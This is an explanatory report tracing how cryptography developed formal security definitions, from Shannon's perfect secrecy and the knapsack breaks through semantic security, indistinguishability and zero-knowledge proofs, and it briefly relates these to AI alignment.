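# How cryptography and privacy research settled on formal definitions, and what AI alignment can borrow

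## What a formal security definition contains, and how cryptography worked without one

Cryptography is the study of methods for keeping messages secret, and for detecting forged or altered ones, when someone is trying to defeat those methods. Data privacy, a related field, is the study of how to publish facts about a group of people without exposing the individuals in it. Both fields began with simple goals that nobody could check, such as "keep it secret" and "do not expose anyone", and both now have mathematical definitions that most of their specialists accept. How does a field get from an informal worry to an accepted definition?

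The question now matters in practice for artificial intelligence. An AI system is aligned if its behaviour and aims match what the people responsible for it intend. A system that has passed every test so far may still fail the next one, and two people who disagree about whether it is honest cannot settle the matter without an exact definition of honesty.

### The parts of a definition

This report uses "definition" in the narrow sense given in *On the Role of Definitions in and Beyond Cryptography* (Rogaway, 2004), which reserves the word for a mathematically rigorous statement of some significant notion in a field. Phillip Rogaway is a cryptographer who helped write several of the definitions now in use, so he is describing the value of work that is partly his own. A security definition has four parts.

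A formal security definition starts with syntax, which describes the type of object being discussed. An encryption scheme, for instance, consists of an algorithm that generates keys, one that encrypts and one that decrypts, and decryption must recover the original message. The syntax doesn't require secrecy, so even a scheme that sends every message unchanged satisfies it, as Blömer (2006) points out in *Randomness and Secrecy*. Rogaway insists on keeping syntax separate from security, because nobody can say what an object should achieve before saying what it is.

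The next component is the attack model, which fixes what the adversary may see and do. The adversary is any algorithm, within stated limits on computing power and access, that tries to make the scheme fail. *New Directions in Cryptography* (Diffie and Hellman, 1976), which proposed public-key encryption, already listed three attack models. In the first, the adversary has only ciphertext (encrypted text). In the second, it also has some matching plaintext. In the third, it can choose messages and see them encrypted. The third can arise in practice, since a firm that sends a proposal to a competitor may well cause the competitor to encrypt that text for its own headquarters. An attack model limits the adversary's abilities but not its strategy, because nobody can foresee every strategy.

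The third part is the goal, meaning the event that counts as a break, and intuitive definitions of it often fail. In the standard textbook *Introduction to Modern Cryptography*, Katz and Lindell describe how students define secure encryption. Many begin with "no adversary can find the key", but a scheme that ignores the key and outputs the message satisfies this. "No adversary can find the message" allows a scheme to reveal 90% of it, which could include the salary in an employment contract. "No adversary can find any character of the message" still allows a scheme to reveal whether the salary exceeds $100,000. "No meaningful information" leaves "meaningful" undefined. Katz and Lindell endorse the answer that no adversary can compute any function of the message from the ciphertext. Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali turned that idea into a mathematical definition in 1982.

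Last comes the advantage, a number for how much better a given adversary does than guessing.

### A worked case: bits that look random

Programs constantly need random bits, but true randomness is scarce. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random string, the seed, into a longer string that should look random. In the early 1980s, Manuel Blum and Micali, and separately Andrew Yao, worked out what "look random" should mean. Rogaway uses their answer as a first example of a definition.

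The syntax of a pseudorandom generator is a function G from strings of n bits to strings of N bits, with N larger than n. A function that outputs 200 zeros for every 100-bit seed fits this syntax, but it is useless as a pseudorandom generator.

Its quality depends on how well an algorithm D, called a distinguisher, can identify which of two games it is playing. In both games, D can press a button any number of times.

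- **Game 1:** at each press the game picks a fresh random 100-bit seed s and hands D the string G(s).
- **Game 0:** at each press the game picks a random 200-bit string and hands that to D.

When D is ready it outputs 1 if it takes itself to be in Game 1, and 0 otherwise. Its advantage against G is

Adv(D) = Pr[D outputs 1 in Game 1] − Pr[D outputs 1 in Game 0].

A distinguisher that tosses a coin outputs 1 half the time in either game, so its advantage is 0, while one that is nearly always right has an advantage near 1.

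D needs only one press against the all-zeros generator. It outputs 1 if it receives 200 zeros and 0 otherwise. In Game 1 it always outputs 1. In Game 0 it outputs 1 only if 200 random bits are all zero, which has probability 2⁻²⁰⁰. Its advantage is therefore 1 − 2⁻²⁰⁰, which is almost 1. A slightly less trivial generator, from Rogaway (2012), *Constructing Cryptographic Definitions*, outputs its seed twice. D checks whether the two halves match, and its advantage is 1 − 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

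Every generator G has a distinguisher D that beats it. D presses once, receives a string Y, computes G on all 2ⁿ seeds, and outputs 1 if any result equals Y. It always outputs 1 in Game 1, but does so in Game 0 with probability at most 2ⁿ⁻ᴺ, because G has at most 2ⁿ outputs among 2ᴺ strings. Its advantage is therefore at least 1 − 2ⁿ⁻ᴺ, which is never below one half. But for n = 100 the search takes 2¹⁰⁰ evaluations of G, or some 40 trillion years at a billion a second, and a definition that counted this as a break would rule out every generator.

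Hence two more terms. An algorithm is *efficient* if its running time is at most some fixed power of n (polynomial time). A quantity ε(n) is *negligible* if it eventually falls below the inverse of every power of n: for every c > 0 there is a K such that ε(n) < n⁻ᶜ whenever n ≥ K. So 2⁻ⁿ is negligible and n⁻¹⁰ is not. The two notions fit together, because repeating an attack with a negligible chance of success a polynomial number of times still leaves a negligible chance. Once G accepts seeds of every length, the definition is short: G is secure if every efficient distinguisher has negligible advantage against it. (Rogaway and Mihir Bellare later argued for stopping at the advantage itself and letting users decide how small is small enough.)

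Nobody has proved unconditionally that any generator meets this standard. Katz and Lindell explain that unconditional proofs for most modern schemes would require answers to open questions about the limits of computation. Cryptographers instead prove security conditionally, using a *reduction*, which shows that anyone who breaks the new system could also solve a problem believed to be hard.

A simple example shows how a reduction works. Let G be a trusted generator, and let G′ run G and then flip every bit of the output. Suppose some distinguisher D′ has advantage δ against G′. We can build a distinguisher D for G that flips every bit of each string it receives, runs D′ on the result, and returns the answer D′ gives. In Game 1, D′ receives exactly the outputs of G′. In Game 0, it receives flipped random strings, which are still random. D therefore has advantage δ against G and takes barely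 longer to run than D′, so if G is secure, δ must be negligible. The reduction shows that G′ is secure if G is, but it doesn't show that G is secure. Reductions in research papers have far more intermediate steps but follow the same logic.

### What "accepted" means

No theorem can prove that a definition captures what people meant by a word. Katz and Lindell list what persuades cryptographers that one does: it has the consequences people intuitively expect, it is equivalent to another definition that looked quite different, it rules out the known attacks, and (perhaps most important) it survives years of scrutiny. Rogaway holds that people invent definitions to benefit some community, and that the best test of a definition is how much that community later uses it.

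A definition counts as accepted when researchers use it in papers, standards bodies adopt schemes built to meet it, and people who build attacks treat a violation of it as a real break. An outsider can check each of these. Authenticated encryption, which protects a message against both reading and forgery, had no definition until about 2000. Within a few years, the US standards institute NIST had standardised two schemes designed around the idea, CCM and GCM. Rogaway reports that people who build attacks on block ciphers (the basic components of most encryption) no longer insist on recovering the key before they call an attack convincing.

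A definition can even help an attacker. In 2001 the US National Security Agency proposed a scheme for authenticated encryption called Dual Counter Mode. Rogaway, who says he is no great codebreaker, broke it in less than a day, and others broke it about as fast. He thinks he could do this because he understood the definition and the agency's designers did not. He was guessing about the designers, whom he had not interviewed, but the speed of the break is hard to explain if the definition was a mere formality.

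A definition can be widely accepted and still not fit every use. Katz and Lindell describe encryption schemes that were proven secure and that engineers then put on smart cards, where attackers recovered the key by measuring how much power the card drew. The proofs were correct, but their attack model did not include power measurements.

### Secrecy before 1982

Rogaway dates the arrival of definitions in cryptography to Goldwasser and Micali's work of 1982, while admitting in a footnote that this simplifies the history. It does, because one exact definition of secrecy is a generation older. Shannon, in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, published in 1949 from material in a confidential report of 1946, assumed an enemy who knows the cipher in use, lacks only the key, and has unlimited time. The cipher has *perfect secrecy* if, for every message M and every ciphertext E,

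P(M | E) = P(M).

The condition means that intercepting the ciphertext E does not change the probability the enemy assigns to any message M. By Bayes' theorem, P(M | E) = P(M) · P(E | M) / P(E), so the condition amounts to P(E | M) = P(E), which means a given ciphertext is equally likely whichever message the sender chose.

Shannon used this condition to prove that there must be at least as many keys as messages. Because decryption has to work, a single key carries different messages to different ciphertexts, so it produces at least as many ciphertexts as there are messages. Each of these ciphertexts has a probability above zero, and by the condition that probability is the same whatever the message. For any message M, some key must therefore carry M to each of them. Each key carries M to only one ciphertext, so these keys must all be different. For messages of N bits, this means a key of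 at least N bits. Blömer adds that the correspondents can use each key only once.

A one-word answer needs very little key. Shannon's example uses two keys. Key A turns "yes" into 0 and "no" into 1, and key B does the reverse. The one-time pad, in use since the 1920s, does the same for every bit of a long message, and Shannon thought such systems suitable for correspondence between the highest levels of command. Diffie and Hellman observed that the pad needs so much key that it is far too expensive for most other purposes.

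Everyone else used short keys, and an enemy with unlimited time can usually recover a message encrypted with a short key. The message was protected by the amount of work needed to recover it, but nobody had a satisfactory definition of that work. Shannon proposed measuring it in man-hours and conceded that the ideas were hard to make precise enough for theorems. He also suggested designing a cipher so that breaking it would require solving a problem already known to be laborious. This was the outline of a security reduction, more than thirty years before cryptographers formalized the idea.

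According to Rogaway, cryptographers devised a scheme, waited for attacks, revised the scheme and waited again. Diffie and Hellman write that inventors in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries had offered mathematical arguments for their ciphers by counting the possible keys. Attackers broke those ciphers so regularly that such proofs lost credibility, and cryptographers instead tested ciphers by having skilled codebreakers attack them. Shannon's figures show that a large number of keys doesn't make a cipher secure. A cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another has 26! keys, and trying them at one per microsecond would take about 3 × 10¹² years. Yet about 30 letters of ciphertext are normally enough to determine an English message, and a solver who counts letter frequencies can rule out most of the keys without trying them. Testing by experts was also unreliable, because,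 as Shannon noted, new methods had often broken ciphers designed to resist every known one.

The public-key system that Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman proposed in 1978 went through the whole cycle in public. It was based on the knapsack problem, which is to find which numbers from a given list add up to a given total.

The receiver starts with secret weights 2, 3, 7 and 15, each larger than the sum of those before it. This makes it easy to find which weights add up to a given total, by repeatedly subtracting the largest remaining weight that fits. To disguise the weights, the receiver multiplies each by 17, takes the remainder on division by 31, and publishes the results, 3, 20, 26 and 7. To send the bits 1, 0, 1, 1, a correspondent adds the first, third and fourth public weights and transmits the total, 36. The receiver multiplies 36 by 11, which undoes the multiplication by 17, and takes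 the remainder on division by 31 to get 24. Since 24 is 15 + 7 + 2, the receiver knows that the first, third and fourth bits are 1. An eavesdropper sees only 36 and the public weights, which have no visible pattern. With a hundred weights instead of four, the scheme looked hard to break, because finding which weights add up to a given total is, in general, the knapsack problem. That problem is NP-complete, meaning that a fast method for it would give fast methods for a huge class of problems that have resisted decades of effort.

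By December 1978, Shamir and Zippel had broken a simplified version of the Merkle-Hellman scheme and suggested ways to strengthen the full one (*On the Security of the Merkle-Hellman Cryptographic Scheme*, 1978). Adi Shamir broke the basic scheme on 20 April 1982, and Odlyzko explains the attack in *The Rise and Fall of Knapsack Cryptosystems*. The multiplication only partly hides the easy weights. For each public weight, some unknown whole number divided by that weight gives a fraction very close to a secret ratio, which is the same for all the weights. Because these fractions are so close together, an attacker can find a ratio that turns the public weights back into an easy sequence. It need not be the receiver's own ratio, because any that works will decrypt messages. Lagarias later proved that a version of the attack runs in polynomial time and breaks all but a small fraction of keys,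 and that this fraction shrinks as the number of weights grows.

Gina Kolata's report for *Science*, which a Usenet user reposted as *Knapsack Code Broken* (dhp, 1982), already described two repairs. Hellman advised people to scramble the weights more than once, and another variant added noise. Shamir, who had just collected the $100 that Merkle had offered for a break, predicted "an infinite game" of new variants and new attacks. Ernest Brickell later broke the version with repeated scrambling.

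The NP-completeness of the knapsack problem did not show that the knapsack scheme was secure. NP-completeness concerns only a problem's hardest cases, as Diffie and Hellman had noted in 1976, and the knapsacks in public keys were specially built so that the key's owner could solve them easily. No reduction connected the general problem to the scheme, so a fast attack on the scheme did not imply a fast algorithm for knapsacks in general.

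Odlyzko also records a smaller flaw that experts had noticed in such schemes. Whether the transmitted total is odd or even reveals something about the message. In the miniature version, the total 36 is even and only the first and last public weights are odd, so an eavesdropper can tell that the first and last bits of the message are equal. Nobody ever found a way to exploit this, though people thought it suspicious. It was impossible to say whether this was a break, because Merkle and Hellman had not stated exactly what an eavesdropper must be unable to learn.

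## 1982–1988: Semantic security and the test that replaced it

The definition of secrecy that cryptographers adopted in the 1980s grew out of a question about poker. Robert Floyd, a computer scientist, had asked whether two people who don't trust each other can play a fair game over the telephone, without cards. In *Mental Poker*, Shamir, Rivest and Adleman (1979) proved that this is impossible, then gave a protocol for doing it that they called correct and complete.

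The proof needs only a deck of three cards, X, Y and Z, with one card dealt to each player. Suppose Alice and Bob exchange some messages, after which Alice holds X and Bob holds Y. If X is the only card Alice could hold after those messages, Bob can identify it by trying every computation she might have made. If she could hold any of the three, she might hold the same card as Bob. So there must be exactly two cards she could hold, and the same goes for Bob. But any two pairs chosen from three cards overlap, so both players could end up with the same card.

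The protocol gets around this proof because Bob's search, though finite, would take far too long. Alice encrypts each of the 52 card names under her secret key, shuffles the encrypted cards and sends them to Bob. Bob returns five, which Alice decrypts to see her hand. He then picks five more for himself, encrypts them again under his own key and sends them to Alice. She can remove her layer of encryption first because the order of the layers makes no difference. She sends the cards back, and Bob removes his layer to see his hand.

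Shamir and colleagues wanted each player to have no information about the other's hand. But their main requirement for the encryption was only that nobody could work out the key from a message and its ciphertext. This requirement is close to the first inadequate definition on Katz and Lindell's list, and it failed in practice.

Their suggested encryption raises a card's number to a secret power and keeps the remainder after dividing by a large prime. Richard Lipton noticed that this preserves squares. A number is a square modulo 11, for example, if it is the remainder when some square number is divided by 11, so the squares are 1, 3, 4, 5 and 9. The secret power has to be odd for decryption to work, and an odd power takes squares to squares and non-squares to non-squares. Cubing 3, a square, gives 27, which leaves 5, also a square, while cubing 2, a non-square, gives 8, also a non-square.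 Bob can quickly test whether a number is a square modulo a prime, so he can sort both the card names and the encrypted cards into squares and non-squares. This gives him roughly one bit of information about each card, as Fortune and Merritt (1985) explain in *Poker Protocols*. Since Bob picks both hands, he can also give himself cards from whichever group is better.

Lipton considered having the players choose card names that are all squares, but saw no guarantee that this repair would keep other bits hidden. Coppersmith's *Cheating at Mental Poker* later described two more ways to cheat if the players implement the scheme carelessly. The knapsack schemes went through the same cycle of repair and attack.

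In *breaking provably secure systems*, Lipton (2010) recalls a lunch at which Goldwasser and Micali insisted that the cheating paper had been important to their thinking about semantic security. Lipton's memory of being praised is weak evidence, but Goldwasser and Micali had also cited the attack in the opening pages of their own work.

### Why public-key encryption has to be random

In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message with a published key, but only the key's owner can decrypt it. The best-known schemes of the time, including the RSA scheme of Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, were deterministic, so encrypting the same message with the same key always produced the same ciphertext. In *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker*, Goldwasser and Micali (1982) compared such schemes to covering one's face with a handkerchief. The handkerchief hides a person's identity from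 most people, but not from their mother, and everyone can still see their height and hair colour.

The mother is like an eavesdropper who knows that only a few messages are possible. *The Notion of Security for Probabilistic Public-key Cryptosystems* (Sloan, 1986), a master's thesis that Micali supervised, gives the example of a message that must be a number from 0 to 10. The eavesdropper encrypts all eleven numbers with the public key and sees which result matches the intercepted ciphertext. For a playing card, this takes at most 52 encryptions. The attack works no matter how hard the encryption is to reverse, because the eavesdropper never reverses it.

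A larger set of messages defeats this search, but the ciphertext still leaks some information. A deterministic scheme always encrypts a message to the same ciphertext under a given public key, so whether that ciphertext is odd or even is a fact about the message that anyone can read off. Sloan doesn't claim that this fact is interesting, but no deterministic public-key scheme can meet a definition that forbids leaking any information at all.

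Adding randomness to a message by hand before encrypting it doesn't guarantee that the message stays secret. Suppose you send a single bit by choosing a long random number x, setting its last binary digit to your bit, and encrypting x. Goldwasser and Micali showed how this can fail. Take the function that turns x into gˣ modulo a prime p, for a suitable fixed g. People believed that it was hard to recover x from the result, but x is even exactly when the result is a square modulo p, which anyone can check, so the last bit is public. A colleague suggested putting the bit in a random position and using the first seven bits of x to record the position. This isn't guaranteed to be secure either, because a function can be hard to reverse as a whole and still reveal those seven bits and a few others.

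Goldwasser and Micali therefore built randomness into encryption. The sender tosses coins while encrypting, so each message has a great many possible ciphertexts, but each ciphertext decrypts to only one message.

### The two definitions

*Probabilistic Encryption* (Goldwasser and Micali, 1984), the journal version of the work, gave two definitions of security. The first, *semantic security*, requires that anything an efficient adversary can compute about a message from its ciphertext, it could also have computed without the ciphertext. Sloan later gave the definition in this form, for keys in a public directory:

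An efficient adversary sees the public key pk and names a probability distribution over messages of the same length. The sender draws a message m from it and encrypts m to get a ciphertext c. Let f be any function of the message, and let p be the probability of the most likely value of f(m), averaged over keys. Someone who has not seen c can do no better than to guess that value, and is right with probability p. The scheme is semantically secure if, for every such adversary A and every f,

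Pr[A(pk, c) = f(m)] ≤ p + ε(n),

where n is the security parameter, which sets the length of the key, and ε is negligible.

In the employment contract example, f(m) could record whether the salary exceeds $100,000. If 80% of the firm's contracts are below that figure, anyone who guesses "below" is right 80% of the time. Semantic security requires only that seeing the ciphertext not noticeably improve on that 80%. The journal version allows almost any f, even one that no algorithm can compute. The 1982 version covered only yes-or-no facts that are easy to compute, and assumed that all messages were equally likely. Goldwasser and Micali described semantic security as Shannon's perfect secrecy with a limit on the adversary's computing power.

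They called the second definition polynomial security, and it is now known as *indistinguishability*. It is a game:

1. The adversary sees pk and chooses two messages of the same length, m₀ and m₁.
2. The game tosses a fair coin to get a bit b, encrypts m_b and hands over the ciphertext.
3. The adversary guesses b.

An encryption scheme passes the test if every efficient adversary, given an encryption of either m₀ or m₁, guesses which message it contains with probability of success at most ½ + ε(n), where ε is a negligible function of the security parameter n. No deterministic public-key scheme can pass, because the adversary can encrypt m₀ with the public key and compare the result with the ciphertext it was given.

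The two definitions are equivalent, although the second is a rather odd description of secrecy. People who encrypt a contract want to hide its contents. They aren't especially worried that someone will tell it apart from one particular alternative, and a real eavesdropper seldom knows that the message is one of two possibilities.

### Why they are equivalent

First, a scheme that fails the game also fails semantic security. Suppose an adversary can find two messages, m₀ and m₁, whose encryptions it can tell apart. Let the sender choose one of them, m, by flipping a fair coin, and let f(m₀) = 0 and f(m₁) = 1. The adversary can then use the ciphertext to guess f(m) correctly more than half the time, which nobody can do without it.

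The other direction takes more work. *GM-Security and Semantic Security Revisited* (Dodis and Ruhl, 1999) gives a short proof. Suppose a scheme is not semantically secure, so that some algorithm A guesses f(m) from the ciphertext with probability at least p + δ, where δ is not negligible. To use A in the game, we draw m₀ and m₁ independently from the distribution on which A succeeds and submit both. We then run A on the ciphertext we receive to get a value v. If v equals only f(m₀), we answer 0, and if it equals only f(m₁), we answer 1. Otherwise, we toss a coin.

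Say the ciphertext was an encryption of m₀. (The other case is the same with the names swapped.) Then v = f(m₀) with probability at least p + δ, because that is what A is good at. The message m₁ had nothing to do with the ciphertext, so v = f(m₁) with probability at most p. The coin tosses are right half the time, which gives

Pr[correct] = ½ + ½(Pr[v = f(m₀)] − Pr[v = f(m₁)]) ≥ ½ + δ/2.

If A could raise the guess about salaries from 80% to 90%, this player would win the game at least 55% of the time.

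The player has to compare v with f(m₀) and f(m₁), so the proof works only if an efficient algorithm can check the value of f. Dodis and Ruhl build this restriction into their definition, and ask what use a guess is to an adversary who can't verify it. But Goldwasser and Micali had already written in 1982 that understanding a message is dangerous even if the eavesdropper can't prove what it says. They were right, since a bidder who is 90% sure of a rival's offer can act on it. The restriction is weaker than Dodis and Ruhl's argument implies, though, because it only requires that someone who knows m could check f(m).

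Goldwasser and Micali's own proof needs no restriction because it never computes f. It searches for two messages such that A gives some particular answer noticeably more often on encryptions of one than of the other, and those two messages are enough to win the game. The conclusion is weaker, however, because an edge of δ in guessing f becomes an edge of roughly δ² in the game.

### A scheme that passes

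To show that these definitions could be met, Goldwasser and Micali used the property that had spoiled the poker game, whether a number is a square. Testing this is easy modulo a prime. It is also easy modulo a product N of two large primes for someone who knows the primes, but in 1984 nobody knew an efficient method for anyone else. Gauss had discussed the problem in 1801.

The public key consists of N and a number y that is not a square modulo either prime. To encrypt each bit of a message, the sender picks a fresh random r that shares no factor with N, then sends r² modulo N if the bit is 0 and y·r² modulo N if it is 1.

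Take N = 77, which is 7 × 11, and y = 76. With r = 2, the bit 0 becomes 4. The bit 1 becomes 76 × 4 = 304, which leaves 73 on division by 77. The receiver knows the factors 7 and 11 and can work out the squares modulo each:

| Ciphertext | Modulo 7 (squares: 1, 2, 4) | Modulo 11 (squares: 1, 3, 4, 5, 9) | Bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4, a square | 4, a square | 0 |
| 73 | 3, not a square | 7, not a square | 1 |

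With primes too large for lists, the receiver raises the ciphertext to the power (p − 1)/2 modulo each prime p, which gives 1 for squares and −1 for non-squares. (Both published versions of the scheme print the decoding rule with 0 and 1 swapped, a slip that affects nothing else.)

If the sender had used r = 3, the bit 0 would have become 9 instead of 4. Even with this small key, each bit has 15 possible ciphertexts. With a real key the number is enormous, so encrypting 0 and 1 and looking for a match doesn't help an eavesdropper.

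The number y must be a non-square modulo both primes, because the Jacobi symbol, which can be computed quickly without knowing the factors, shows whether a number is a non-square modulo exactly one of them. If the key used y = 2, which is a square modulo 7 but not modulo 11, anyone could read every message by computing this symbol. The number 76 is a non-square modulo both, so the Jacobi symbol is the same for encryptions of 0 and of 1.

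The scheme makes messages much longer, because it encrypts each bit as a number about as long as N. But it has a proof of security, which is a reduction of the kind described earlier. Suppose an adversary wins the game with the messages 000 and 111, because some test T outputs 1 on 20% of the encryptions of 000 and on 80% of the encryptions of 111. We can change 000 into 111 one bit at a time, going through 100 and 110. The frequency with which T outputs 1 rises by 60 percentage points over these three steps, so at least one step raises it by 20 or more. Suppose it is the step from 100 to 110.

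Only the second bit changes in that step, so T can be used to detect squares. To test whether a number z is a square modulo N, we encrypt 1 for the first position and 0 for the third, put z in the second, and run T. If z is a square, T receives an encryption of 100. Otherwise, it receives an encryption of 110 and outputs 1 noticeably more often.

One run of T gives only weak evidence about z, so we run it many times. Multiplying z by random squares produces as many new numbers of the same type as we need. We run T on these and count how often it outputs 1, then do the same with known squares, which are easy to make. If the two frequencies match, z is a square. So anyone who can win the game can also solve Gauss's problem with as little error as they like. A separate theorem shows that publishing y doesn't make the problem easier.

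The proof needs two specific messages to move between. A direct proof of semantic security for a new scheme would have to handle an unknown function, an unknown distribution and an arbitrary success rate p all at once. *Psst—It's The Definition* (2013) explains that the game was the better form of the definition because it drops the function and the distribution and fixes the benchmark at one half. The hard proof of equivalence had to be done only once. Since then, cryptographers have been able to establish semantic security, the more meaningful property, by proving that a new scheme meets the easier game-based definition. The 1982 paper already contained the two-message test as a step in a proof, but it became a definition in its own right only in the journal version.

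### A third definition, and what agreement proves

Using information theory, Andrew Yao (1982) studied the information that a feasible computation can extract, and defined secrecy in terms of data compression. Suppose Alice wants to send Bob a long list of messages in as few bits as possible, and both are limited to efficient computation. The encryption scheme is secure if giving them both all the encrypted messages, but not the decryption key, reduces the average number of bits needed per message by at most a negligible amount.

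Sloan presents an argument by Charles Rackoff that a scheme that fails the guessing game also fails Yao's definition. Suppose some test can tell encryptions of m₀ and m₁ apart slightly better than by chance. Let every message on Alice's list be m₀ or m₁ with equal probability, so each carries one bit of information. If her list is 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, she sends Bob only whether each neighbouring pair differs: yes, no, yes, no. That is four bits for five messages. Bob now knows that the list is either 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 or its opposite, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0. He runs the test on each ciphertext and picks the list that agrees with more of the results. If the list is long enough, he is almost certain to be right. With the ciphertexts, Alice needs to send one bit fewer, which is not negligible even when spread over a list of polynomial length, so the scheme fails Yao's definition.

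Sloan also proves the converse by replacing the true ciphertexts one at a time with encryptions of an unrelated message and looking for the step at which the compression starts to get worse. Micali, Rackoff and Sloan published the equivalence of all three definitions in a journal in 1988. Sloan took the equivalence as evidence that "the right formalization of the notion of security has been reached".

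But Sloan's thesis itself reports that the original definitions were not equivalent. Goldwasser and Micali had let the key-generation algorithm take the message distribution as input. Sloan modifies a secure scheme of this type so that, when all n-bit strings are equally likely, the algorithm produces an encryption method that sends the all-zeros and all-ones messages unencrypted. For any other distribution, it behaves normally. The modified scheme fails the game, since an adversary can submit those two messages. It is still semantically secure, because each of the two messages has probability 2⁻ⁿ under that distribution, so the leak barely changes the adversary's average success. It satisfies Yao's definition for the same reason.

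Sloan's remedy was to tell the key generator nothing about the messages. The sabotage must then be present for every message distribution, including one in which the sender always chooses between all zeros and all ones. Under that distribution, the system also fails semantic security. Yao's definition needed changes too, including a slightly stronger model of computation, because a ciphertext might help Alice and Bob compress messages merely by giving them a shared random string.

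Sloan describes these as minor technical choices and gives two reasons for the change to key generation. The first is that it makes the three definitions equivalent, which is circular if the equivalence is then used as evidence for them. The better reason is that cryptographers normally want schemes that are safe whatever people send, and Goldwasser and Micali's own scheme already met this stricter standard. A firm whose software is designed for random strings may still one day send a row of zeros. The attempt to prove equivalence therefore exposed a weakness in the original wording of semantic security, which may have been more valuable than the equivalence itself.

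The three definitions were also not fully independent. Goldwasser and Micali wrote two of them in the same paper, where they proved that one implied the other. Yao's definition matters most here because it started from a different body of theory.

By 1986 cryptographers had proved several protocols secure using the two-message game, and Sloan asked whether these were secure in general or only by that particular standard. Because the three definitions are equivalent, a proof under any one of them also holds under the other two.

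Agreement among the three definitions can't show that their shared assumptions are right. Sloan found that the definitions agree within each of two settings but not across them. In one setting, the receiver generates a key after the sender has chosen a message. In the other, the key is already in a public directory, so the message can depend on it. A definition for the directory setting can't guarantee security for every possible message, because the message could be the secret decryption key itself, and nobody had ruled out that encrypting that key would reveal it.

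All three definitions also assume an adversary who only listens. Goldwasser and Micali pointed out in 1984 that eavesdropping was not the only possible attack, and cryptographers later needed stronger definitions for chosen-ciphertext attacks, in which the adversary can get other ciphertexts decrypted. The small example above shows the gap. Someone who intercepts the ciphertext 4 can multiply it by the public number 76 and pass on 73, which the receiver will decrypt as 1 instead of 0. The attacker has reversed the message without learning what it was, which is not a break under any of the three definitions.

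## 1985–2001: Security defined by comparison with an ideal world

The two-message test covers an eavesdropper, who should learn nothing from an encrypted message. It doesn't cover a poker player, who has to learn their own five cards but nothing about anyone else's hand, and who may cheat to find out more. Between 1985 and 2001, cryptographers worked out how to define the limits on what a participant may learn in almost any task, beginning with proving a theorem.

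### Proof by conversation

A proof usually reveals more than the fact that a statement is true. The easiest way to prove that 77 is not prime, for example, is to reveal its factors, 7 and 11. In *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (1989, first presented in 1985), Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff asked how much a proof has to reveal, and they widened the notion of a proof to answer this.

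In an *interactive proof*, a prover with unlimited computing power exchanges messages with an efficient verifier, and both can toss coins. For statements of length n, two conditions must hold, where ε is negligible:

- **Completeness:** if the statement is true and both sides follow the protocol, the verifier accepts with probability at least 1 − ε(n).
- **Soundness:** if the statement is false, the verifier accepts with probability at most ε(n), whatever the prover does.

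In *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson gave an example that uses graphs. A graph is a set of numbered points, some of them joined by lines. Two graphs are isomorphic if renumbering the points of one turns it into the other. A graph with 30 points has about 2.7 × 10³² renumberings, so nobody can check them all to show that two such graphs are not isomorphic.

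To test a prover's claim that two graphs are not isomorphic, the verifier secretly picks one of them at random, randomly renumbers its points, and asks the prover which graph it started from. If the graphs are not isomorphic, the prover can always tell. If they are, the renumbered graph is equally likely to have come from either, so even a prover with unlimited computing power is right only half the time and passes m rounds with probability 2⁻ᵐ. The verifier becomes convinced of something it could not have worked out alone, which is why later proposals for debate between AI systems start from interactive proofs.

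### What it means to learn nothing

Goldwasser and colleagues called a proof *zero-knowledge* if the verifier gains nothing from it except the conviction that the statement is true. To make this exact, they defined the verifier's view as its own coin tosses together with all the messages. A proof is zero-knowledge if, for every efficient verifier V\*, there is an efficient algorithm S, the *simulator*, that can produce such views from the statement alone. No efficient test D may tell the simulated views from real ones, so for every true statement x,

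|Pr[D(view of V\* on x) = 1] − Pr[D(S(x)) = 1]| ≤ ε(n).

Two details of this definition are easy to get wrong. First, the view has to include the verifier's coin tosses. Suppose the verifier uses its coin tosses to pick a secret number, squares it modulo 77 and sends the result, and the prover replies with a random square root of it. If the secret number is 2, the verifier sends 4, which has four square roots modulo 77: 2, 9, 68 and 75. The messages alone seem harmless, since anyone could produce a similar pair by choosing the root first and squaring it. But half the time the reply lets the verifier, who knows the secret number, factor 77. For example, if the prover replies with 9, the verifier can compute the factors as 9 − 2 = 7 and 9 + 2 = 11.

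The definition must also cover verifiers that don't follow the protocol. In the proof that two graphs are not isomorphic, an honest verifier learns nothing because it already knows the answer to every question it asks. A dishonest verifier could send a graph from elsewhere and learn which of the two original graphs it matches. Goldwasser and colleagues described the same weakness in a similar proof about squares, where a verifier could send the number 42 to find out whether it is a square.

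### A simulator at work

Goldreich and colleagues also gave a zero-knowledge proof that two graphs *are* isomorphic. Let the graphs be G₀ and G₁, and suppose the prover knows a renumbering φ that turns G₀ into G₁. Each round has four steps:

1. The prover picks a random renumbering π, applies it to G₁, and sends the resulting graph H.
2. The verifier tosses a coin and asks to see how H arises from G₀ or from G₁.
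3. If the verifier asked about G₁, the prover sends π. If it asked about G₀, the prover sends the renumbering that applies φ and then π.
4. The verifier checks the answer.

Take four points, and let G₀ have the lines 1–2, 2–3 and 3–4. The renumberings might be as follows:

| Point | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ, from G₀ to G₁ | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| π, from G₁ to H | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| φ then π, from G₀ to H | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

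G₁ then has the lines 2–4, 4–1 and 1–3, and H has 3–4, 4–1 and 1–2. Someone who saw both of the last two rows could work out φ. The bottom row sends point 1 to 3, and π sends 2 to 3, so φ must send 1 to 2. But the verifier sees only one of these rows for each H, and either row alone is just a random renumbering.

If the graphs are not isomorphic, H can't be isomorphic to both, so a cheating prover fails each round with probability at least one half. The chance of passing all 40 rounds is less than one in a trillion.

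The simulator has to produce the same kind of conversation without knowing φ. It does so by guessing the verifier's question in advance:

1. It tosses a coin to choose G₀ or G₁, applies a random renumbering ψ to that graph, and calls the result H.
2. It runs the verifier V\* on H to see which graph V\* asks about.
3. If V\* asks about the graph the simulator chose, ψ is a correct answer. The simulator records the round and moves on. Otherwise it restores V\* to its earlier state and tries again with new coin tosses.

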